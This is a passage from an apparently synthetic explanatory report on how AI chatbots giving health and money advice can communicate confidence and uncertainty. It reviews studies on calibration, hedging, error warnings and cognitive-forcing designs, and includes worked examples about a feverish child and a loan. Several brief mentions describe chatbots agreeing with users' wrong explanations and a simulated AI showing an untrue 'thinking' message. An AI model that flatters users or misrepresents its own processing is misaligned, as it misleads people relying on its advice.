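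Teach-back might not work as well with a chatbot as it does with a nurse. AHRQ's *Tool: Teach-Back* describes patients and family caregivers who repeat a procedure step by step and then demonstrate it before they leave hospital, but a text chatbot can't watch a demonstration. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might also accept a wrong explanation. Each extra question takes time, so teach-back makes most sense when an important decision depends on the person noticing a particular sign.

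### Rewriting an answer about a child's fever

Suppose the parent writes that a two-year-old has a temperature of 38.6°C and asks whether he needs a doctor. The following answer is invented, but it has many of the faults described above:

> I'm sorry to hear that your son is unwell. Please note that I am not a doctor. Fever is a common response to infection and may have many causes, most of them viral, although bacterial causes cannot be excluded. Rest and fluids may help. In some cases, it may be advisable to seek medical attention, particularly for younger infants or if symptoms are severe, persistent or concerning. If he deteriorates, consider urgent assessment. Paracetamol or ibuprofen may be appropriate for some children. Is he drinking normally, and does he have any other symptoms?

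Nothing in the answer is clearly false, but the parent still doesn't know whether to stay at home. It mentions self-care, medical attention and urgent assessment without making clear which applies now, and it leaves the parent to decide what "severe" or "deteriorates" means.

The first change is to ask the questions before giving the advice:

> Is he floppy, drowsy or hard to wake? If so, call 111 now, or 999 if you think it is an emergency.
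>
> If not, is he breathing faster than usual or working harder to breathe? Has he had a wet nappy in the last 8 hours? Does he have a rash? Does he have any medical conditions or take any medicines?

The most serious signs come first, with an instruction the parent can follow without waiting for another reply from the chatbot. These signs are from NHS Fife's *About Fever in Children*, which tells parents to seek urgent advice for a child who is floppy, drowsy or difficult to wake. The questions about breathing and wet nappies use signs from Healthier Together's *Fever / High Temperature*, an NHS page for parents. The last question prompts the parent to mention any medicine that weakens the immune system.

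Suppose the parent replies that the boy wakes easily, is breathing normally, had a wet nappy an hour ago and has no rash, medical conditions or regular medicines. The chatbot could then write:

> You can look after him at home for now, because he wakes easily, is breathing normally and has had a wet nappy. Give him plenty to drink and keep checking on him. Call 111 straight away if he breathes faster than usual or works harder to breathe; goes 8 hours without a wet nappy; gets a rash; becomes floppy, drowsy or hard to wake; or gets worse and you are worried. Call 999 if you think it is an emergency. I can't examine him, so trust what you see over what I have said. Ask me before you give him any medicine. This advice is for a two-year-old, and babies need different advice. You can check what I've said on the NHS page *Fever in children*.

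The action now comes first, and "for now" shows that the decision remains open. The parent can check the reasons given, unlike the original statement about viral infections. A list of signs replaces "deteriorates", and the parent makes the same telephone call for any of them, so they don't have to judge how urgent each symptom is, except to recognise an emergency.

The rewritten answer replaces the general disclaimer with "I can't examine him" and explains what the parent can do about that limit. Removing the sympathetic opening is the most debatable cut. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 77 critical comments called answers cold and 37 called them too sympathetic, so some parents would miss it.

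The rewrite also leaves out NHS guidance not to give ibuprofen to a child who is dehydrated or has chickenpox, or to one with asthma unless a doctor has recommended it. Including this would make the answer longer for every parent, even those who don't plan to give any medicine. The invitation to ask first keeps the answer short, but it protects only parents who do ask.

Checking the advice may not settle the question either, because official sources can differ. If the boy's temperature were 39.2°C, NHS Fife would tell his parent to seek urgent advice, because it applies a threshold of 39°C to all children over three months. The national NHS page applies that threshold only to babies aged three to six months. A chatbot that had both pages could tell the parent to call anyway, since an unnecessary call does much less harm than a missed illness. Whatever it advises, it should name the page it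 used, so that a parent who finds the other one can see why the advice differs.

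## How should an AI say how sure it is?

A suggestion can be clear and still be wrong, so people also need to know how much to rely on it. This is difficult with household money questions, because the right answer often depends on a detail in a contract or a tax return, and a mistake may take years to appear. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), the data analytics company JD Power asked 4,000 people about their finances, and 40% had used AI to help manage them in the previous three months.

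### A couple with a loan

Suppose a couple have £5,000 in a savings account that pays 4% a year. They also owe £5,000 on a loan at 7%, which they must repay in full in twelve months. They ask a chatbot whether to use the savings to repay the loan now. They would avoid £350 in loan interest and give up £200 in savings interest, so the chatbot advises them to repay and be £150 better off. But if the lender charges £200 for early repayment, they will lose £50.

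Suppose also that seven in ten lenders don't charge for early repayment. The chatbot could truthfully tell the couple that its advice has a 70% chance of being right for them. It could say that it gets nine out of ten money questions right, which would be true even if this answer were wrong. Or it could say that it doesn't know whether their lender charges for early repayment.

Knowing which fact is missing helps the couple most, because they can look it up in the loan agreement, and the 70% then becomes either 100% or 0%. Some uncertainty can't be resolved this way. Nobody can look up next year's share prices, so someone deciding how to invest needs a probability or a range.

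A missing fact does the most harm when nobody points out that it's missing. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain imagines a retired 63-year-old woman who asks a chatbot when to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. It tells her to claim now and gives its reasons, but doesn't account for her spouse being younger and in poor health. That can reverse the answer, and she may not find out for years.

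### What calibration means

An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(right, given a stated confidence of c) = c

An AI system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A single answer can't show whether a system is calibrated, because a wrong answer given with 90% confidence may be one of the 10% expected to be wrong.

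Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions about money and get 75 right. A careful user has time to check 50 of the answers and starts with those given with the least confidence.

| System | Stated confidence | Right answers | Average gap between the two | Mistakes among the 50 answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers, 60% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 0 points | 20 of 25 |
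| B | 90% on 50 answers, 60% on the other 50 | 40 and 35 | 10 points | 15 of 25 |
| C | 75% on all 100 answers | 75 | 0 points | 12 or 13 of 25 |

System B is overconfident when it reports 90% confidence and underconfident when it reports 60%. System C is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the user choose what to check. Researchers use "discrimination" to mean giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A useful system needs both discrimination and calibration.

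### Why a confident tone is weak evidence

Chatbots seldom attach a percentage to their answers, so people tend to judge how sure a chatbot is by its tone. A language model learns its tone largely from human writing, which is full of confident statements. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes evidence that when models state their confidence, they imitate the language in their training text and don't reflect real uncertainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats it as settled that models make firm statements when the evidence justifies only a hedged answer or none.

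People can't reliably find out whether a chatbot's answer is correct by asking if it is sure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models' confidence in their answers was largely unrelated to whether those answers were correct. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, this difference raised their confidence from close to 0% to as high as 60%.

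*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that models can give useful confidence figures with their answers. But rewording the request for confidence could change the figure for the same answer, sometimes by enough to change a decision. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also mislead, because the model can confidently repeat the same mistake.

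An AI's advice can barely change when a prompt is repeated and still depend heavily on an unreliable answer from the user. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven language models the profiles of 800 real households and asked what proportion of its investments each household should hold in shares. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, the advised proportion moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they changed only the answer to a question about attitude to risk, it moved by 24 to 35 points, or £4,800 to £7,000 for a household with £20,000 to invest. People often answer that question differently when asked again.

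Telling the models that the risk answer was unreliable made some of them steadier, but it also moved the advice for cautious people towards a standard middling portfolio. For people unwilling to take any risk, the recommended holding in shares rose from 4% to 22%. A household that asked only for the recommendation would not learn how much it depended on one ticked box.

Readers also misjudge how likely an AI's answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared measures of three language models' confidence with the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations. The people's confidence matched the models' real accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did. The paper then estimated what would happen if each person saw only explanations whose wording fitted the model's confidence. People's confidence would be closer to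 the models' real accuracy, and they would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although some of the gap between people and models would usually remain.

Jain advises readers to call an expert when an AI gives a polished, certain answer to a hard money question. But if tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, a confident tone is not a good reason to distrust it. His other warning signs are more useful because people can recognise them without judging the prose: large sums, tax consequences, anything irreversible and anything that depends on personal details.

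### Hedges and percentages

The simplest way to express doubt is a verbal hedge, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", 92% after "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's".

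Reliance differed by 40 points between "pretty sure" and "quite sure", though few people could say what separates the two. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, so the order of the middle ones may be partly chance. Chance can't explain the difference between the extremes. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that language models diverge from people in how they put uncertainty into words, so a model may not mean the same thing by these phrases as its readers do.

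Hedges can still improve decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed uncertainty, people followed fewer wrong answers and were more accurate. The effect was clearest for first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". Perhaps readers take these as being about the answer in front of them, whereas an impersonal hedge such as "it's not clear" seems to be about medicine. The experiment is more than two years old, and people who now see such phrases every day may pay less attention to them.

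People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more exact. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

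Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one exchange with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, some sources, sources with a cautious or confident sentence, or nothing. These additions slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. The effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct, as one would expect, since a confidence figure is only a guide for people who don't know that yet. People were sceptical about the medical answer whatever came with it. The study measured impressions of a single exchange, and nobody had to act on the answer.

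### Counting moles

A percentage can also mislead people who understand it. In an invented example, 1,000 people each photograph a mole with a phone app, and 10 of the moles are cancerous. The app catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. It is right about 90% of the moles, but only 9 of the 108 it flags are cancerous, or about 8%.

| | Cancerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
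| App raises the alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| App raises no alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The app is right about 900 of the 1,000 moles, so its maker can truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. But of the 108 people who get an alarm, only 9 have cancer, which is about 8%. The same calculation in percentages is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.083

Most people would find that formula hard to work out in their heads, and many would take the 90% as their own chance of having cancer. The version with whole people uses natural frequencies, meaning counts that all come from one group. It requires only one comparison, 9 out of 108, and reminds readers of the harmless moles.

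The table also shows that an app's overall accuracy may tell people little about whether a particular answer is right. An app that never raised an alarm would be right about 990 moles out of 1,000 but would miss every cancer. The 8% also depends on which moles people photograph. If they photographed only moles that had recently changed, perhaps 100 in 1,000 would be cancerous. The same app would then catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so half of its alarms would be right. An app that asks why the person is worried can therefore give a much better estimate of the chance of cancer than one that doesn't.

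An 8% chance of cancer is still worth having checked, because it is about eight times the risk before the photograph and a doctor can find out whether the person has cancer. The AI could say, "Of 108 people who get this alarm, 9 have cancer, so have it checked, but it is probably harmless." This gives the person a reason to make an appointment and helps them worry less while they wait.

There is some evidence that showing an AI's uncertainty as a frequency helps. In an experiment on skin cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, described in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), this format helped people adjust their reliance on the AI more appropriately and made them less likely to favour what they already believed. Age and familiarity with statistics also affected how well people and the AI decided together, so the format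 won't help everyone equally.

A picture can show the same counts, for example as 108 small squares with 9 of them dark, so that the reader doesn't even have to divide. Other pictures are harder to read. Rollwagen and colleagues gave nurses and shift planners graphs that forecast how many staff a hospital ward would need. A band around each forecast showed a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100. The users often misread the bands, which also made them less confident in their decisions. They were professionals working with a familiar kind of problem, so a similar graph on a pension website would probably confuse more people.

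### General warnings that the AI makes mistakes

A company that can't give a confidence figure for each answer can at least warn people that its system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants played clinicians who had to classify tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60-to-40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

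In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on equally close samples where the AI was right | Errors later on the first kind of sample, without the AI |
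|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% are wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% are correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: No figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

(The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.)

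Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to stress the risk of error than the rate of success. Their first experiment doesn't establish this, because the difference between people told the error rate and people told the success rate could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was between people who read "20% are wrong" and people who read no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of their work with the AI.

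The general warning almost halved errors in the second experiment but made hardly any difference in the third, which used the same task. People who never had the AI got 4% of these samples wrong, so most of the errors in the other groups came from following the AI, even though anyone could see which colour was in the majority. Some participants kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was taken away. The warning may have reduced this, but there was no clear difference between warned and unwarned people at that stage of the third experiment either.

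Knowing the AI's error rate was not enough to keep people from following its wrong recommendations. In the first experiment, participants who had read no figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they had followed more of its wrong recommendations than any other group. People who know how often an AI is wrong still have to notice which answers are wrong.

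### Explaining a particular weakness

Describing how a system fails may help more than a bare warning, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Participants first read one of five introductions, one of which explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's score a lot even though the lesion was the same.

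People who read about this weakness rated individual assessments differently from people who got the least information, but they did not differ consistently from people who had seen examples of the AI at work. Their overall trust in the system was much the same. On average, the introduction people got explained about 3% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the particular 15 cases they saw explained about 31%.

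Ventura and colleagues infer that experience matters more than information. The 31% needs some caution because the measure includes accuracy, which differed between the sets of cases. In the trust ratings alone, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions a further 5.4%. Participants never learned which assessments were correct, so it isn't surprising that their trust was no better calibrated by the end.

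The introduction also didn't tell people what they could do about the weakness. An app with this fault could ask for three photographs in different light and tell the user if the scores differed. The user would then learn something about the result for their own mole, not just about the app's general limitations.

### Does the voice matter?

Some assistants speak their advice, and a voice can sound sure or hesitant. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read eight short descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They then heard a recommendation that agreed with their choice in half of the cases and contradicted it in the rest. The voice was either human-like, with breaths and hesitations, or flat and mechanical.

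People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, and contradiction lowered it by 0.09. The style of voice made no measurable difference, although people found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy. Participants found both voices rather artificial, and 85% of them were under 35, so the result might differ with a more convincing voice or an older audience.

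Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the pattern as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. Some of the pattern is reasonable, since an adviser's agreement is no reason to change a diagnosis, and agreement from a competent adviser should raise confidence. But the participants had no evidence that this adviser was competent, and the researchers had written its recommendations to agree or disagree regardless of the truth. Agreement therefore made people more confident without making them more likely to be right. The same could happen when someone tells a chatbot what they suspect and it repeats the suspicion in more polished words.

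### Do people throw away good advice when the AI admits doubt?

Some evidence supports the common objection that people who hear about uncertainty will reject advice that would have helped them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's answers reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. The uncertainty explanations in the fact-checking experiment had a similar but very small effect. Some caregivers also said that medical disclaimers lowered their confidence in advice about minor problems.

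Other results give less reason to worry that warnings and hedges make people reject good advice. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, on the close samples where the AI was right, the error rate was at most two percentage points higher for people who saw a warning than for people who didn't. The effect may be larger in other settings, because these participants could see the correct answer for themselves and had little need of the advice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges raised accuracy overall, so avoiding bad advice helped people more than rejecting any good advice hurt them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking individual uncertain words made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at finding its mistakes.

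The effect of hedging depends largely on which answers are hedged. System A got 75 of 100 money questions right. Suppose a hedge makes one reader in five discard an answer. If every answer is hedged, the average reader will discard 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If only the 50 less certain answers are hedged, the average reader will discard 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones. That loses fewer right answers, but readers still discard more right answers than wrong ones. This will happen whenever most of the hedged answers are right.

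So the objection holds if readers can respond to doubt only by discarding the advice. If the same ten readers checked their answers reliably, they would keep the 6 right ones and drop the 4 wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* similarly recommends using low confidence as a trigger for checking. People won't always check unprompted. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showing uncertainty for relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead.

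Checking can also cost too much. After Jain had advised people to take important money decisions to a professional, a reader asked what to do if they couldn't afford one, as Jain (2026) recounts in *Got money questions?*. An AI can help such a person by naming a fact that they can find for free and by saying what it costs to wait. For the couple with the loan, that might be:

> Repaying now would save you about £150 over the year, unless your lender charges for early repayment. I don't know whether yours does. You can find out by looking for "early repayment" in your loan agreement or ringing the lender. If the charge is more than £150, keeping the loan would be cheaper. Waiting a week to check will cost you about £3.

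This answer contains no percentage because the couple can settle the matter themselves. However, the chatbot never asked whether the £5,000 is all the money they have. If it is, and the boiler breaks down in March, they may have to borrow again at a higher rate than the 7% they have just stopped paying.

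## Which designs make people think before they accept advice?

The couple with the loan know whether the £5,000 is all the money they have, but they may follow the advice to repay before they think about that. A designer can add a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion, such as giving their own answer first, which researchers call cognitive forcing. It can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it often makes them less likely to follow right advice too. The extra step helps only if it leads people to consider something that the AI lacked.

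### Choosing what to take off a plate

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors interrupt snap judgements with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and the habit of ruling out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 American adults photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed the carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour for each. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

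Some designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. For comparison, some people worked without AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
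| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

With cognitive forcing, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient less often, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Nor did forcing improve their results over all the meals. Buçinca and colleagues don't give separate results for the meals where the AI was right, but the averages allow a rough estimate:

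advice shown at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

cognitive forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

Forcing seems to have gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the loss cancelled most of the gain. The three forcing designs gave similar results, so the experiment can't show which is best.

People found the forcing designs more complex. On average, they liked and trusted these designs only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that uses those designs could lose users if they can easily switch to a chatbot that answers at once.

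Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among these people, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The evidence for a gap is mixed, because when the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient much more often with forcing (up from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). The gap was clearer for the complete replacement, where only people who enjoy thinking improved reliably.

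People who enjoy thinking hard trusted and liked immediate advice more than designs that forced them to think first, while people who don't enjoy it rated both about equally. The second group may therefore tolerate an extra step better than designers fear, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest trying stricter designs with them.

### Answering before or after the AI

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion should protect people from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever they saw first. Xu and colleagues tested this in their experiment with moles. They randomly assigned participants to give their first judgment of each mole either before or after seeing the AI's verdict. Everyone answered twice to keep the effort equal, so those who saw the verdict first answered again with it hidden.

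Xu and colleagues write in the abstract of their preprint that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, for both lay people and physicians. Their detailed results support this only weakly. Lay participants' final accuracy differed by about half a percentage point between the two orders, no more than would be expected by chance. The share of people who erred on both cases the AI got wrong was about 8 points higher when they saw the AI first, but this difference was not statistically clear after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Among physicians, this share rose most, by 19 points, when the AI's verdict came with written reasons.

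The second look may have hidden part of the effect, because it protected people who saw the AI first. A real app wouldn't remove its verdict and ask users to think again.

Answering first can also make people stubborn. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which medical specialists who answered first used AI advice less, although the AI was more accurate than they were. A parent who has already decided that a fever is harmless might dismiss a correct warning.

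### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of holding back advice. Participants in Germany looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. An AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In an experiment with 80 people, the AI's verdict appeared either with every pair or only if the person pressed a key. When they had to press a key, people asked for the verdict on 27% of the pairs. They were more likely to follow it when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically, apparently because they asked when they were undecided. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed right verdicts that would have corrected their own. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

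Another 77 people always saw the verdict but could ask for the AI's rating of how similar the two faces were. They asked on 20% of the pairs where the AI was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. But people who asked for a rating were less likely to follow the verdict. When the verdict was right, they made more mistakes than people who saw the rating automatically. Kokje and colleagues infer that people wanted the rating when they were already sceptical, and that it didn't change their minds.

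In the last experiment, 86 people gave an answer first and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from theirs. The table compares their mistakes per 1,000 decisions with those they made when the verdict appeared with every pair.

| | Verdict with every pair | Verdict only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no verdict | – | 19 |
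| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

Showing the AI's verdict only when it disagreed with a person's first answer reduced both overreliance and underreliance on the verdicts that people saw. But when someone's first answer matched the AI's wrong one, no verdict appeared and nothing prompted them to look again. In total, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer 28 times in 1,000, compared with 21 when they saw every verdict. The difference in overall accuracy (93.2% against 92.3%) could be due to chance.

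Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but makes people ignore correct advice more often. This fits the experiment with advice on request better than the last one. In the last one, people rejected about 41% of the right verdicts after a disagreement, compared with 6% when a verdict came with every pair. Comparing those rates is misleading, because most verdicts that came with every pair confirmed what people already thought.

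A chatbot that stayed silent whenever it agreed with a parent would have the same weakness. The parent would probably take the silence as reassurance, even though both could have missed the same symptom.

### Arguments against the AI's own suggestion

An AI can also give reasons why its suggestion might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested such counter-explanations with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For example, the AI might give bronchitis as the likely diagnosis, then name another illness that could cause the same cough.

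Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's suggestion, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and this rating predicted how they would treat its next suggestion. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

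Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI adapt to the person's trust in it. If trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and if trust was above 8, it gave reasons against its answer. The supporting reasons cut underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons cut overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Both improved accuracy, and an experiment that combined them gave the best results.

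Showing the same explanations every time worked less well. Supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors less accurate overall. Among lay people working with an overconfident AI, those who saw counter-explanations every time did worse at moments of high trust than those who saw none. They may have stopped weighing the explanations.

Simply making lay people wait 10 seconds after they saw the suggestion also reduced overreliance when their trust was high. When their trust was low, a message that the AI was thinking, shown for 10 seconds before the suggestion, did not make them use more of its correct answers. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning in that time.

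This design would be hard to copy at home, and each version was tested with only 20 or 30 participants. The AI relied on participants reporting their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from behavior instead. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which gave them good grounds for changing their ratings, whereas a parent's trust in a chatbot may depend mostly on how pleasant it has been to use.

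### Evidence for and against each option

All these designs give the person one suggestion to accept or reject. Tim Miller proposed an alternative, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person considers several possibilities, and the AI gives evidence for and against each, without necessarily recommending one. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be the best way to improve decisions in some cases, such as when people have to make many decisions.

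Le and colleagues tested the idea on lay people, who had to say whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. They measured how strongly each feature of the house counted for or against each price:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature, if the option is true) / P(feature, if it is false)]

Suppose that equal numbers of houses have high, medium and low prices, and that 60% of the high-priced houses, 40% of the medium-priced ones and 20% of the low-priced ones have a fireplace. The weight a fireplace gives to each price is the logarithm of that group's percentage divided by the percentage in the other two groups combined. This is log (0.60 / 0.30) ≈ +0.69 for the high price, log (0.40 / 0.40) = 0 for the medium price and log (0.20 / 0.50) ≈ −0.92 for the low price. A positive weight supports a price and a negative weight counts against it. Adding up the weights of all the features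 shows which price the evidence favours.

Each participant saw either the AI's verdict with the evidence for it, the same evidence with the verdict hidden, or the evidence for all three prices with no verdict. People who saw the evidence for all three prices made the best decisions. They overrelied on the AI less than people who saw the verdict, but underrelied slightly more. They also underrelied much less than people who saw only the evidence for a hidden verdict.

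This result is encouraging, but the experiment didn't really withhold the AI's opinion, because people could work it out by adding up the weights. The AI's verdict was essentially the price with the highest total. The benefit may have come from making people put the answer together themselves. Adding weights also assumes that the features are independent. But a well-built house is more likely to have a good kitchen, so the same underlying advantage can count twice.

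People who saw all the evidence focused on it and relied less on their own knowledge. That helps if the evidence is complete, but a buyer who knows that a motorway is coming might give that too little weight if it isn't on the list.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a web tool that applies the same approach to skin cancer, showing evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. Most adults know something about what makes a house expensive, but a lay person who can't judge one written reason about a mole would hardly be better off with a dozen. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) presents this approach, called evaluative AI, as more suitable for experts who make important decisions and have time to explore. It also notes that the approach takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The couple with the loan could use such a comparison over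 a weekend, but it wouldn't suit a parent who needs advice at two in the morning.

### Two separate answers and a tiebreaker

People often choose badly between their own answer and the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a method that removes this choice. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is used, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

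Berger and colleagues simulated this method on ten existing datasets rather than testing it live. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. On average, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide.

The method was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. This makes it a poor choice for someone who mainly fears a rare but serious mistake.

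How the disagreements ended explains this result. In disagreements where the AI was right, people with ordinary advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but tiebreakers gave the correct answer only 47% of the time. Cases that an AI gets wrong seem to be hard for people too.

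The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and that person has to be competent. The people who did worst alone scored 17 points higher than with ordinary AI advice when the tiebreaker was one of the best performers, but slightly lower when it was another weak performer. In the hotel review task, people working alone were right only 51% of the time, and the method did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

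Another parent with no medical knowledge would be a poor tiebreaker about a feverish child, and a nurse on an advice line would be much better. The parent could form a view, ask the chatbot and ring the nurse if the two disagreed. The parent should describe the child before mentioning what the chatbot said, so that the nurse's judgement is independent. In the method Berger and colleagues define, the nurse would then decide. A parent who wants the final say has to treat the nurse's answer as advice, and may then wrongly reject it, just as they would have rejected the chatbot's.

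### When an extra step is worth the trouble

A simple calculation shows what extra thinking has to achieve. Suppose that a person working alone gets 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 questions, the person and the AI disagree on 420:

AI right, person wrong: 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 360

person right, AI wrong: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60

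As with the puzzles, general suspicion would cost this person more right answers than it saved. Compared with always accepting the AI's answer, rejecting some of its answers pays only if

share of wrong advice rejected / share of right advice rejected > disagreements where the AI is right / disagreements where it is wrong

Here the right-hand side is 360 / 60, so the person must reject wrong advice more than six times as often as right advice. That is hard for someone who can only think harder about what they already know.

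People in Kokje and colleagues' last experiment faced a much lower threshold. The AI was right in about 1.8 times as many disagreements as it was wrong, so to do better than the AI alone, people had to reject wrong verdicts at more than about 1.8 times the rate at which they rejected right ones. They rejected 84% of the wrong verdicts they saw and 41% of the right ones, a ratio of about 2, and finished slightly ahead of the AI. In Berger and colleagues' data, the threshold was about 1.6, but people rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 66% of the right advice, a ratio of only 1.2. On average, they would have done better by switching to the AI's answer every time they disagreed.

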